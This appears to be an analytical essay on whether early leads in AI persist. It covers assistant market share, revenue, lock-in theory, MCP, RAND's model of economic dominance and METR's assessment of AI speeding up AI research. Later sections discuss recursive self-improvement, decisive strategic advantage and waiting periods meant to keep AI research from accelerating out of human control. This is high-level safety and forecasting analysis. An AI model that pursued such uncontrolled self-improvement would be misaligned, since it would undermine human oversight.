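ChatGPT's share of prompts can fall without its use falling. If Americans sent 40 percent more prompts in June than in January, ChatGPT received as many as before. Comscore hasn't disclosed how many people its prompt figures cover.

Google gained these users without having the best model. When Gemini passed a billion users in August, Google still hadn't released a flagship model it had promised for June, and its rivals' models were better at programming, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*. Google released its chatbot late, but it already controlled the software on billions of phones, and Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app* attributes most of the growth to the app's installation on Android phones.

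### Using several assistants

Only slightly more Americans use ChatGPT than Gemini, but more than twice as many use ChatGPT as their main assistant. This may be partly because an assistant becomes more useful as it collects a person's past conversations, files and preferences. A participant in *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of people who use several models, stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already had the information that he was "crazy about birds".

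But people who use ChatGPT can also use a rival. Zou, of the company Profound, found that four in five users had tried a second assistant and that about 43 percent used different assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for only 7 percent of users overall, but it was the first choice for 33 percent of those who used AI for programming, close to ChatGPT's 39 percent. A product that is better at a particular task can therefore win users for that task while ChatGPT keeps most other work.

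For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed a more technical group, recruited mainly through online forums. Of 170 active users, 82 percent used at least two assistants. They were about equally satisfied with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but people whose first assistant was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than people who had come to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this difference to habit. It could also exist because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it had already left.

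### Revenue

Business customers have been much less loyal to the first mover. The table combines figures from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI's 2025 figure is estimated from its reported growth.

| | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
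| OpenAI's revenue | about $3.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| Anthropic's share of the two | about 29% | 63% |

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) explains that when a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price, while OpenAI records only its own share. This difference exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but it would have to account for about 41 percent of Anthropic's revenue to erase that lead.

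You and Bye suggest that revenue took off because AI programming tools became good enough around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. That would be a threshold effect, and it created a new market where ChatGPT's huge audience helped little. Anthropic's early success with programmers may not last either. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) cites a report that software engineers are increasingly using OpenAI's models after a series of price cuts.

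OpenAI also earns less from its audience than the audience's size suggests. Its finance chief told investors in August that businesses now bring in more money than consumers. If that was true for the whole quarter, consumers paid less than $5 billion, or about $4 per weekly user over three months. OpenAI is trying to earn more from consumers through advertising, and investors told Forlini that its consumer brand could be a hidden strength.

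### Why being first can help or hurt

In 1988, the management researchers Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery described three main sources of first-mover advantage, the benefit a company gets from entering a market before its competitors. The first company can learn from experience, secure scarce inputs, and win customers who would find it hard or expensive to switch.

Experience often lowers costs. Suppose each doubling of a company's total output cuts its cost per unit by 20 percent. A company that has made 800 units then has about half the cost per unit of one that has made 100. But if both make another 1,000, their totals are 1,800 and 1,100, and the first company's cost per unit is only 15 percent lower. The AI market is growing so fast that early experience soon becomes a small part of the total. Followers can also learn from the leader's products, for example by training on its models'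 answers.

The main scarce input in AI is computing power. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. A company that reserves chips and electricity early can leave too little for others, but it has to pay for them even if demand falls short. OpenAI's head start didn't give it control of computing power, because Google designs its own chips and Anthropic could rent from several suppliers.

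Lieberman and Montgomery also listed advantages of arriving later. A follower can copy what works, avoid the leader's mistakes and wait to see what customers want. It can overtake the leader when the technology or customers' needs change, especially if the leader is slow to give up an older business. OpenAI benefited from coming second in research. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

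### Arthur's model of lock-in

A product can also gain from its users' effect on one another. In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur showed how this can lead to lock-in, a state in which users stay with an early choice even when a better one exists. In his model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B for good. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology also becomes more valuable with every person who has already chosen it, so

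value of a technology = personal liking + r × number of earlier adopters

where r is how much each earlier adopter adds.

Suppose everyone gives their favourite 10 points for personal liking and the other technology 6, and that r is 1. At first, people choose their favourites, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival, as if by coin toss. By chance, A may at some point get five adopters ahead. The next person who prefers B then gets 4 points less from A for liking but 5 points more for its larger following, and so chooses A, as does everyone after them. B could have won in the same way if the early arrivals had come in a different order.

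Escaping becomes harder as the lead grows. When A is five people ahead, B could win back those who naturally prefer it by improving slightly more than 1 point. After another 100 people have chosen A, B would have to improve by more than 101 points.

How much a head start helps depends on r.

| Value added by each earlier adopter | Lead that settles the market | Average number of adopters before that, from an equal start | A's chance of winning if it starts three ahead |
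|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 | 25 | 80% |
| 0.1 points | 41 | 1,681 | 54% |

If r is zero, everybody chooses their own favourite and the market splits in half. Arthur also showed that two technologies can share a market if extra adopters eventually stop adding value.

AI assistants probably have a low r. ChatGPT answers a question about tax equally well however many other people use it, whereas a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. OpenAI can improve its models by studying how people use them, though this benefit probably levels off. Arthur's adopters also choose a single technology once, while most people in Zou's survey had tried at least two assistants. ChatGPT's popularity therefore seems to come more from habit and a famous name than from lock-in in Arthur's sense, which may be why it could lose share so quickly.

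### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

In 1985, the economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example of lock-in, the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes and his partners developed it in the 1870s, partly, by David's account, to keep the typewriter from jamming. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. In 1936, August Dvorak patented a layout that was supposed to be much faster. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days, but hardly anyone switched.

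Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged this story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy study had compared its groups of typists unfairly and that Dvorak had probably been involved in it. In a 1956 government study, QWERTY typists who received extra training did at least as well as those who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that offices kept QWERTY because switching wasn't worth the cost, and they doubted that markets often get stuck with a much worse product.

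Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence on typing speed. But the QWERTY layout has lasted about 150 years, and a first mover can benefit from that whether or not a much better keyboard existed. However, a standard can last much longer than the market control of the company that introduced it. Remington sold the first QWERTY typewriters but gained little lasting power from the layout because competitors were free to copy it.

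### The Model Context Protocol

A more recent example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a company's customer records. Connecting five AI products to 200 tools could take 1,000 separate pieces of software, one for each pairing. A common standard reduces that to 205, because each product and tool needs to support the standard only once.

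Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 and let anyone use it for free. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced its support in April. In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The new body is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. By then, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that make tools and data available to models.

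The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, benefits much more from each new adopter than a chatbot does. Every new tool that supports MCP makes it more useful to AI companies, and every AI company that adopts it gives toolmakers another reason to support it. A slightly better protocol would therefore have trouble replacing it.

Anthropic gained some influence from this. Its engineers knew the standard first, its own products supported it from the start, and Claude can now use tools that other companies have built. But competitors' models can use the same tools. Anthropic can't charge OpenAI for MCP or cut it off, and OpenAI would probably not have adopted the protocol if Anthropic could.

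The standard may even make it easier for Anthropic's customers to leave. A company that has connected its records to Claude through MCP can connect another model to them without starting again. An open standard gives its author more lasting power when the author also owns something that the standard's users need. For example, anyone can copy Android's basic code, but phone makers outside China usually also want Google's app store, and Google sets conditions for including it.

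### Selling complete AI systems abroad

The US government hopes to make other countries long-term users of American AI. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme for exporting complete AI systems. Groups of American companies propose packages that include chips, data systems, models, security and applications for fields such as health care and farming. The government can offer loans and guarantees to support the packages it selects.

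David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, said the US would be winning if 80 percent of the world used American AI technology. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, agree that the competition for global adoption matters but warn that being first to the frontier may not decide it. They think US companies focus on rich countries, which leaves room for China to offer poorer ones "good enough" systems and subsidised infrastructure.

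How long a sale binds the buyer depends on which part of the package would be expensive to replace. The table gives a rough judgement.

| Part | What changing it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Replacing working equipment and adapting software to it | High |
| Cloud services | Moving data and rebuilding systems | Medium to high |
| AI model | Testing another model and redirecting requests to it | Usually low |
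| Applications in hospitals or tax offices | Moving records and retraining staff | High |

Suppose a government buys $1 billion worth of chips that last five years. If it changes supplier after two years and can't resell them, it loses $600 million. Replacing the model that runs on them would cost much less. The seller's lasting influence would therefore come mostly from the chips and applications, and a country with the second-best model could get the same kind of influence by selling those cheaply. The buyer loses less by switching as the chips wear out, so the seller has to win the contract again every few years.

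### RAND's model of economic dominance

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) asks whether a country's early lead in AI could become permanent. It models a leader and a follower that each have AI capabilities, an economy that uses AI, and computing infrastructure. The author's shorter account, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes three feedback loops that could widen the lead:

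- Better AI speeds up AI research, which produces still better AI.
- Wider use of AI generates data that improves the models, which leads to wider use.
- Income from AI pays for more computing power, which makes it possible to improve the models and use them more widely.

Technology also spreads to the follower, and the leader can't expand its infrastructure instantly. If these restraints are stronger than the feedback, the follower catches up. Otherwise even a modest lead keeps growing. In the study, a lead is decisive once the leader's income is 100 times the follower's and the gap is still widening.

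As a simplified example, suppose feedback raises the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's by 30 percent a year and imitation lowers it by 10 percent, so the ratio grows by 20 percent a year. A leader that starts with twice the follower's income would have 100 times the follower's income after about 21 years. If imitation lowered the ratio by 40 percent a year instead, the follower would catch up in less than seven years.

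The author ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions. Between 40 and 60 percent ended in a decisive lead, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly each side could adjust its investment. AI that speeds up AI research played a part in 96 percent of those cases. Only 82 of the 4,000 runs reached dominance without it, nearly all through investment in computing power. The median time to dominance was about 10 years with faster AI research and 14.5 years without it, though with faster research it sometimes took only three.

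Weak early responses worked better than strong late ones because the feedback grows stronger as the gap widens. In the simplified example, if a policy cuts the leader's gain by 25 percentage points a year, a twofold gap that was growing 20 percent a year shrinks by 5 percent instead. If feedback has reached 60 percent a year by the time the gap is tenfold, the same policy only slows the gap's growth from 50 to 25 percent. In the study itself, a policy that slowed the leader's research and limited its computing power prevented dominance in over 90 percent of the cases driven by investment, even when it began at a fivefold gap. It did so in only 12 percent of the cases driven by faster AI research.

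The 40 to 60 percent is the share of the author's chosen assumptions that lead to one country dominating, not the probability that one will, and different ranges would give a different share. The model has only two sides, so a follower can't get help from allies, and it measures income, not military or political power.

OpenAI and Anthropic's history suggests that a large revenue gap can close quickly. In 2023, OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion, while Anthropic earned $41 million over the whole year. Anthropic overtook it within three years, partly because investors gave it money to pay for computing power before its revenue could. However, both companies could use the same chips and raise money from the same investors, and a country under export controls can't count on being able to do either.

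### When a brief lead outlasts the better technology

A user will leave an early choice if

monthly benefit of the alternative × months it will last > cost of switching

Suppose switching assistants would take a person $60 worth of time. If a rival's assistant is worth $5 a month more to them and will stay ahead for four months, they would gain only $20 by switching, so they stay. A company that could save $30,000 a month by changing models would recover the $60,000 it spent on the change in two months. This would explain why most consumers have stayed with ChatGPT while developers have moved between OpenAI and Anthropic.

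Since March 2023, a different company has taken the record about every four months, so consumers have little reason to keep switching to the best model. This can help a company that was once ahead. But someone choosing their first assistant has no existing one to switch from, and may use the one already on their phone. A brief lead helps a company most if it comes just before most people make their first choice.

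That choice gives the first mover lasting power only if it can charge users or cut them off. OpenAI can do both with ChatGPT, but Anthropic can't do either with MCP. Even a company with that control has to stay fairly close to the frontier to keep its users. If a rival's assistant were worth $20 a month more for a year, users would gain $240 by switching, and a $60 switching cost would deter few of them.

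## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better ways to train the next model. If a better model does this work faster, its owner gets the next model sooner, and that model speeds up work on the one after it. In the extreme form, called recursive self-improvement, AI builds its successors without human help.

The strongest argument that a small lead can decide who ends up with power is that AI can speed up AI research. A company with a better model for AI research could use it to improve its next model, which would help it stay ahead. A better hacking model lets a company break into more networks, but the break-ins don't improve its next model. AI speeding up AI research played a part in nearly all the RAND simulations in which one country came to dominate the world economy.

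### What faster progress does to a three-month lead

Epoch AI reports that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so three months of progress adds about 3.5 points. At double that speed, three months would add about 7. How the lead changes depends on who speeds up and when.

The table shows where two companies that start three months apart stand a year later. The lead is how long the follower would take, at its own pace, to reach the leader's current level.

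| Who doubles their speed | Gap in points | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3.5 | 3 months |
| Both, on the same day | 3.5 | 1.5 months |
| Both, each on reaching the same level of capability | 7 | 3 months |
| Only the leader | 17.5 | 15 months |

The second row describes a tool that helps every AI researcher, such as a model anyone can buy. The follower then closes the old gap in half the time.

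In the third row, each company speeds up when its own model becomes good enough to help. The leader alone runs at double speed for three months, which widens the gap from 3.5 to 7 points. Then the follower reaches the same level and speeds up too. If a task has a fixed threshold, the follower still reaches it three months after the leader. In a contest, the leader is better off because of the wider gap.

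In the last row, the gap widens by 14 points a year for as long as the follower stays slow. But three months after the leader speeds up, the follower has a model as good as the one that made the speedup possible. If the follower still can't keep pace, something other than the model must be limiting it, such as a shortage of chips or a method the leader has kept secret.

The situation in the third row can still become dangerous if progress keeps accelerating. At ten times the present speed, a three-month lead would mean a gap of 35 points.

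### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers.

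Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which also covers unreleased models. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times. The usual gain is 14 points a year, so at 1.1 to 2.9 times that rate, a three-month lead is worth between 4 and 10 points.

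METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used METR's chart to put the current rate at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If METR's guess is right, AI supplies about 11 of the 14 extra points. A company that had this help three months before its rival would gain slightly less than 3 points from it. OpenAI closed a larger gap in November, when it caught up with Claude Fable 5.2 within eight days.

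There is also reason to doubt that Anthropic is pulling away from other developers. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Epoch's public scores suggest something similar. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, the index rose 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that this pseudonymous blogger has kept since that year, offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and it may have been the same improvement arriving later. Epoch AI also connects the 2024 acceleration with reasoning models, which appeared before AI agents could do much research. If nostalgebraist is right, METR measured a follower catching up with the leader and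 then passing it.

METR saw evidence that might settle this, but the public can't see it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge that a rival could use as soon as it leaked.

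Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which applies whether the company observes or expects the acceleration. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early warning threshold in July.

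On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The feedback therefore still depends on human researchers, and a rival can hire some of them.

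### OpenAI's loss data

OpenAI has published a different measure of its progress. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen:

loss = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0, and one that always gave the right token a 50 percent chance would have a loss of 0.69. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reports the same quantity as log-perplexity.

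OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on part of its own code, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and counts by token, as is usual, the typical probability that the models assigned to the right token rose from 37 to 40 and then to 47 percent.

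*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate.

AI may not be the main reason for the sudden drop in loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that had saved up two years of ordinary improvements would show a sudden drop in loss even if its researchers worked no faster than before. Loss would fall more slowly once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

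Nor does a lower loss translate directly into a more capable model. Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from his article, with scores on Anthropic's version of the index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
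|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 ranks third of the four models despite having the lowest loss. A follower with worse pretraining could therefore still have the better model.

Loss also has an unknown floor above zero, because some text is unpredictable however good the model is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this uncertainty among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself admits. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.6, but only 13 percent if it were 0.3.

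General capability scores haven't shown as sharp a break as OpenAI's loss has. In a research note, METR hypothesizes that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic has published its own loss curve, but each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes and can't tell which company is ahead or by how much.

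Pachocki thinks AI could produce many pretraining advances in quick succession as soon as 2027. Those advances would go directly into the next model, and the first company to have them would be in the situation described in the third row of the earlier table, or the fourth if it could keep the methods secret.

### Kokotajlo's argument about gradual progress

Many critics of the idea of a decisive strategic advantage expect AI to change the world gradually, while several developers remain close in capability. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued that such an advantage would still be possible. His post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* accepts the critics' picture of a new Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster than the old one.

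Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times faster, 30 years of it would take three years, and at 100 times faster, less than four months. An AI project could plausibly get that far ahead of its rivals without any sudden jump.

The argument shows that "gradual" and "decisive" are compatible, but it requires very fast progress. For the 93-day lead over the best open-weight model to equal 30 years, progress would have to be about 118 times as fast as in Kokotajlo's historical examples. For the seven-month gap that Pimpale estimates between the US and China, it would have to be about 51 times as fast. METR's factor of two compares the pace of AI progress with its own recent past, so it doesn't show how close the world is to either speed.

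Kokotajlo also assumed that a lead would last the same number of months even as everything else sped up. Countries were once decades behind others partly because machines, skills and ideas spread slowly. If AI also speeds up copying and spying 50-fold, a seven-month lead could shrink to a few days. Kokotajlo later wrote that a key argument in his post was flawed.

A country that was 30 years ahead also had armies and factories to match. An AI developer equally far ahead in research still has to get weapons built, and it would face nuclear-armed states that it might not be able to disarm even with a large lead.

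### Computing, harder problems and copying

AI researchers learn much of what they know from experiments, which need chips and time. Experiments that AI can't shorten limit the total speedup. If these experiments take up a third of a project's time, AI has to do the other two-thirds four times as fast to double the overall speed. A better model might ease this limit by choosing experiments that need less computing.

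This restraint doesn't always help the follower. If chips limit research, the company or country with more chips can run more experiments. The leader may then be the only one that speeds up, and may keep its lead even when both sides have equally good models.

Diminishing returns are better for followers, because the leader reaches the hard problems first. If each improvement makes research 20 percent faster but takes 30 percent more work than the last, each step takes about 8 percent longer than the one before, and after ten steps progress is less than half as fast. If each improvement takes only 10 percent more work, the steps get shorter, and after ten improvements a step takes 42 percent of the original time. So a fairly small difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find determines whether progress slows down or accelerates explosively.

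Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns either, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. This evidence concerns the near future at one company and doesn't show how long an acceleration could continue once the easier improvements were gone.

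Copying also limits the lead. If a rival can reproduce every new method within four months, through published papers, former employees or theft, the leader can never be more than about four months ahead in methods. But a four-month lead is a larger gap in points when progress is faster: about 5 points at today's pace, 9 at double the pace and 47 at ten times the pace.

A leader can also slow the copying by keeping its best model for its own researchers. Rivals then can't train on the model's answers or use it in their own research. The leader loses sales this way, so a company that pays for its chips out of revenue can't keep it up for long, though a government project might.

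### How much lead a company can afford to spend

A company that thought a few weeks would decide everything would not willingly give up those weeks. One test of this is the law that Anthropic's chief executive proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). It would require AI companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to stop AI research from accelerating out of human control.

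Anthropic itself has adopted an experimental wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

Research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so each wait delays progress by less than its own length. But a company has to wait again with every new model, and the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days.

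The next table subtracts those delays from two present leads to show how much of each would remain when the leader reached superintelligence. It assumes that the follower neither waits nor slows down.

| Lead today | After 14-day waits | After 60-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days (best open-weight model) | 56 days | 33 days behind |
| 7 months (US over China, by Pimpale's estimate) | about 6 months | about 3 months |

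A follower that depends on copying the leader would slow down too, so these figures probably overstate how much of its lead the leader would lose. They also depend on a forecast of technology that doesn't exist yet. By this estimate, the US would stay ahead of China under the 60-day version if its lead is seven months, but not if it is three.

Anthropic has no clear public lead over OpenAI that it could use to slow down. A law that bound every American company would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, which helps explain why Amodei wants one. He opposes a general pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build the most powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company was able to recover from those sacrifices, since it still reached the top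 of the index in November.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next model may be a smaller sacrifice than it looks. Amodei calls it "very substantial", according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Anthropic goes six weeks longer without the new model but loses very little knowledge.

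Critics think even the longer wait would add too little safety. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Lifland would like a wait longer than 90 days and thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years. The American lead over China is far too short to allow that, so he thinks it would require an agreement between the two countries.

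### Signs that followers are falling behind

The leaders are pulling away if followers take longer and longer to reach the levels the leaders have reached, on tests that neither has nearly mastered. A growing gap in points isn't enough to show this, because the gap can also grow when both sides progress faster. In hacking, open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, less than the year before. If the next few open-weight models were eight, ten and then twelve months behind, the leaders would be pulling away.

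The simulated network Zero Energy can help test whether the lead is widening. If the present lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to break into it by April 2027. Failure by then could be due to bad luck or poor training in hacking, but if open-weight models still can't break in at the end of 2027, that would be hard to explain without a widening lead.

The record on Epoch's index has passed from one top company to another about every four months since March 2023. If these changes came at random at that rate, a year without one would happen about 5 percent of the time. So a company that held the record for a year would probably have an advantage its rivals couldn't copy.

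All three signs depend on public models and could appear late. If a company used its best model only for its own research, the public gap might stay small while the real gap grew. Outsiders could detect this only if evaluators had METR's kind of access at several companies and compared the companies' rates of progress. If the leader's pace had doubled twice and the second company's had doubled once, the leader would be pulling away, even if the two were selling equally good models.
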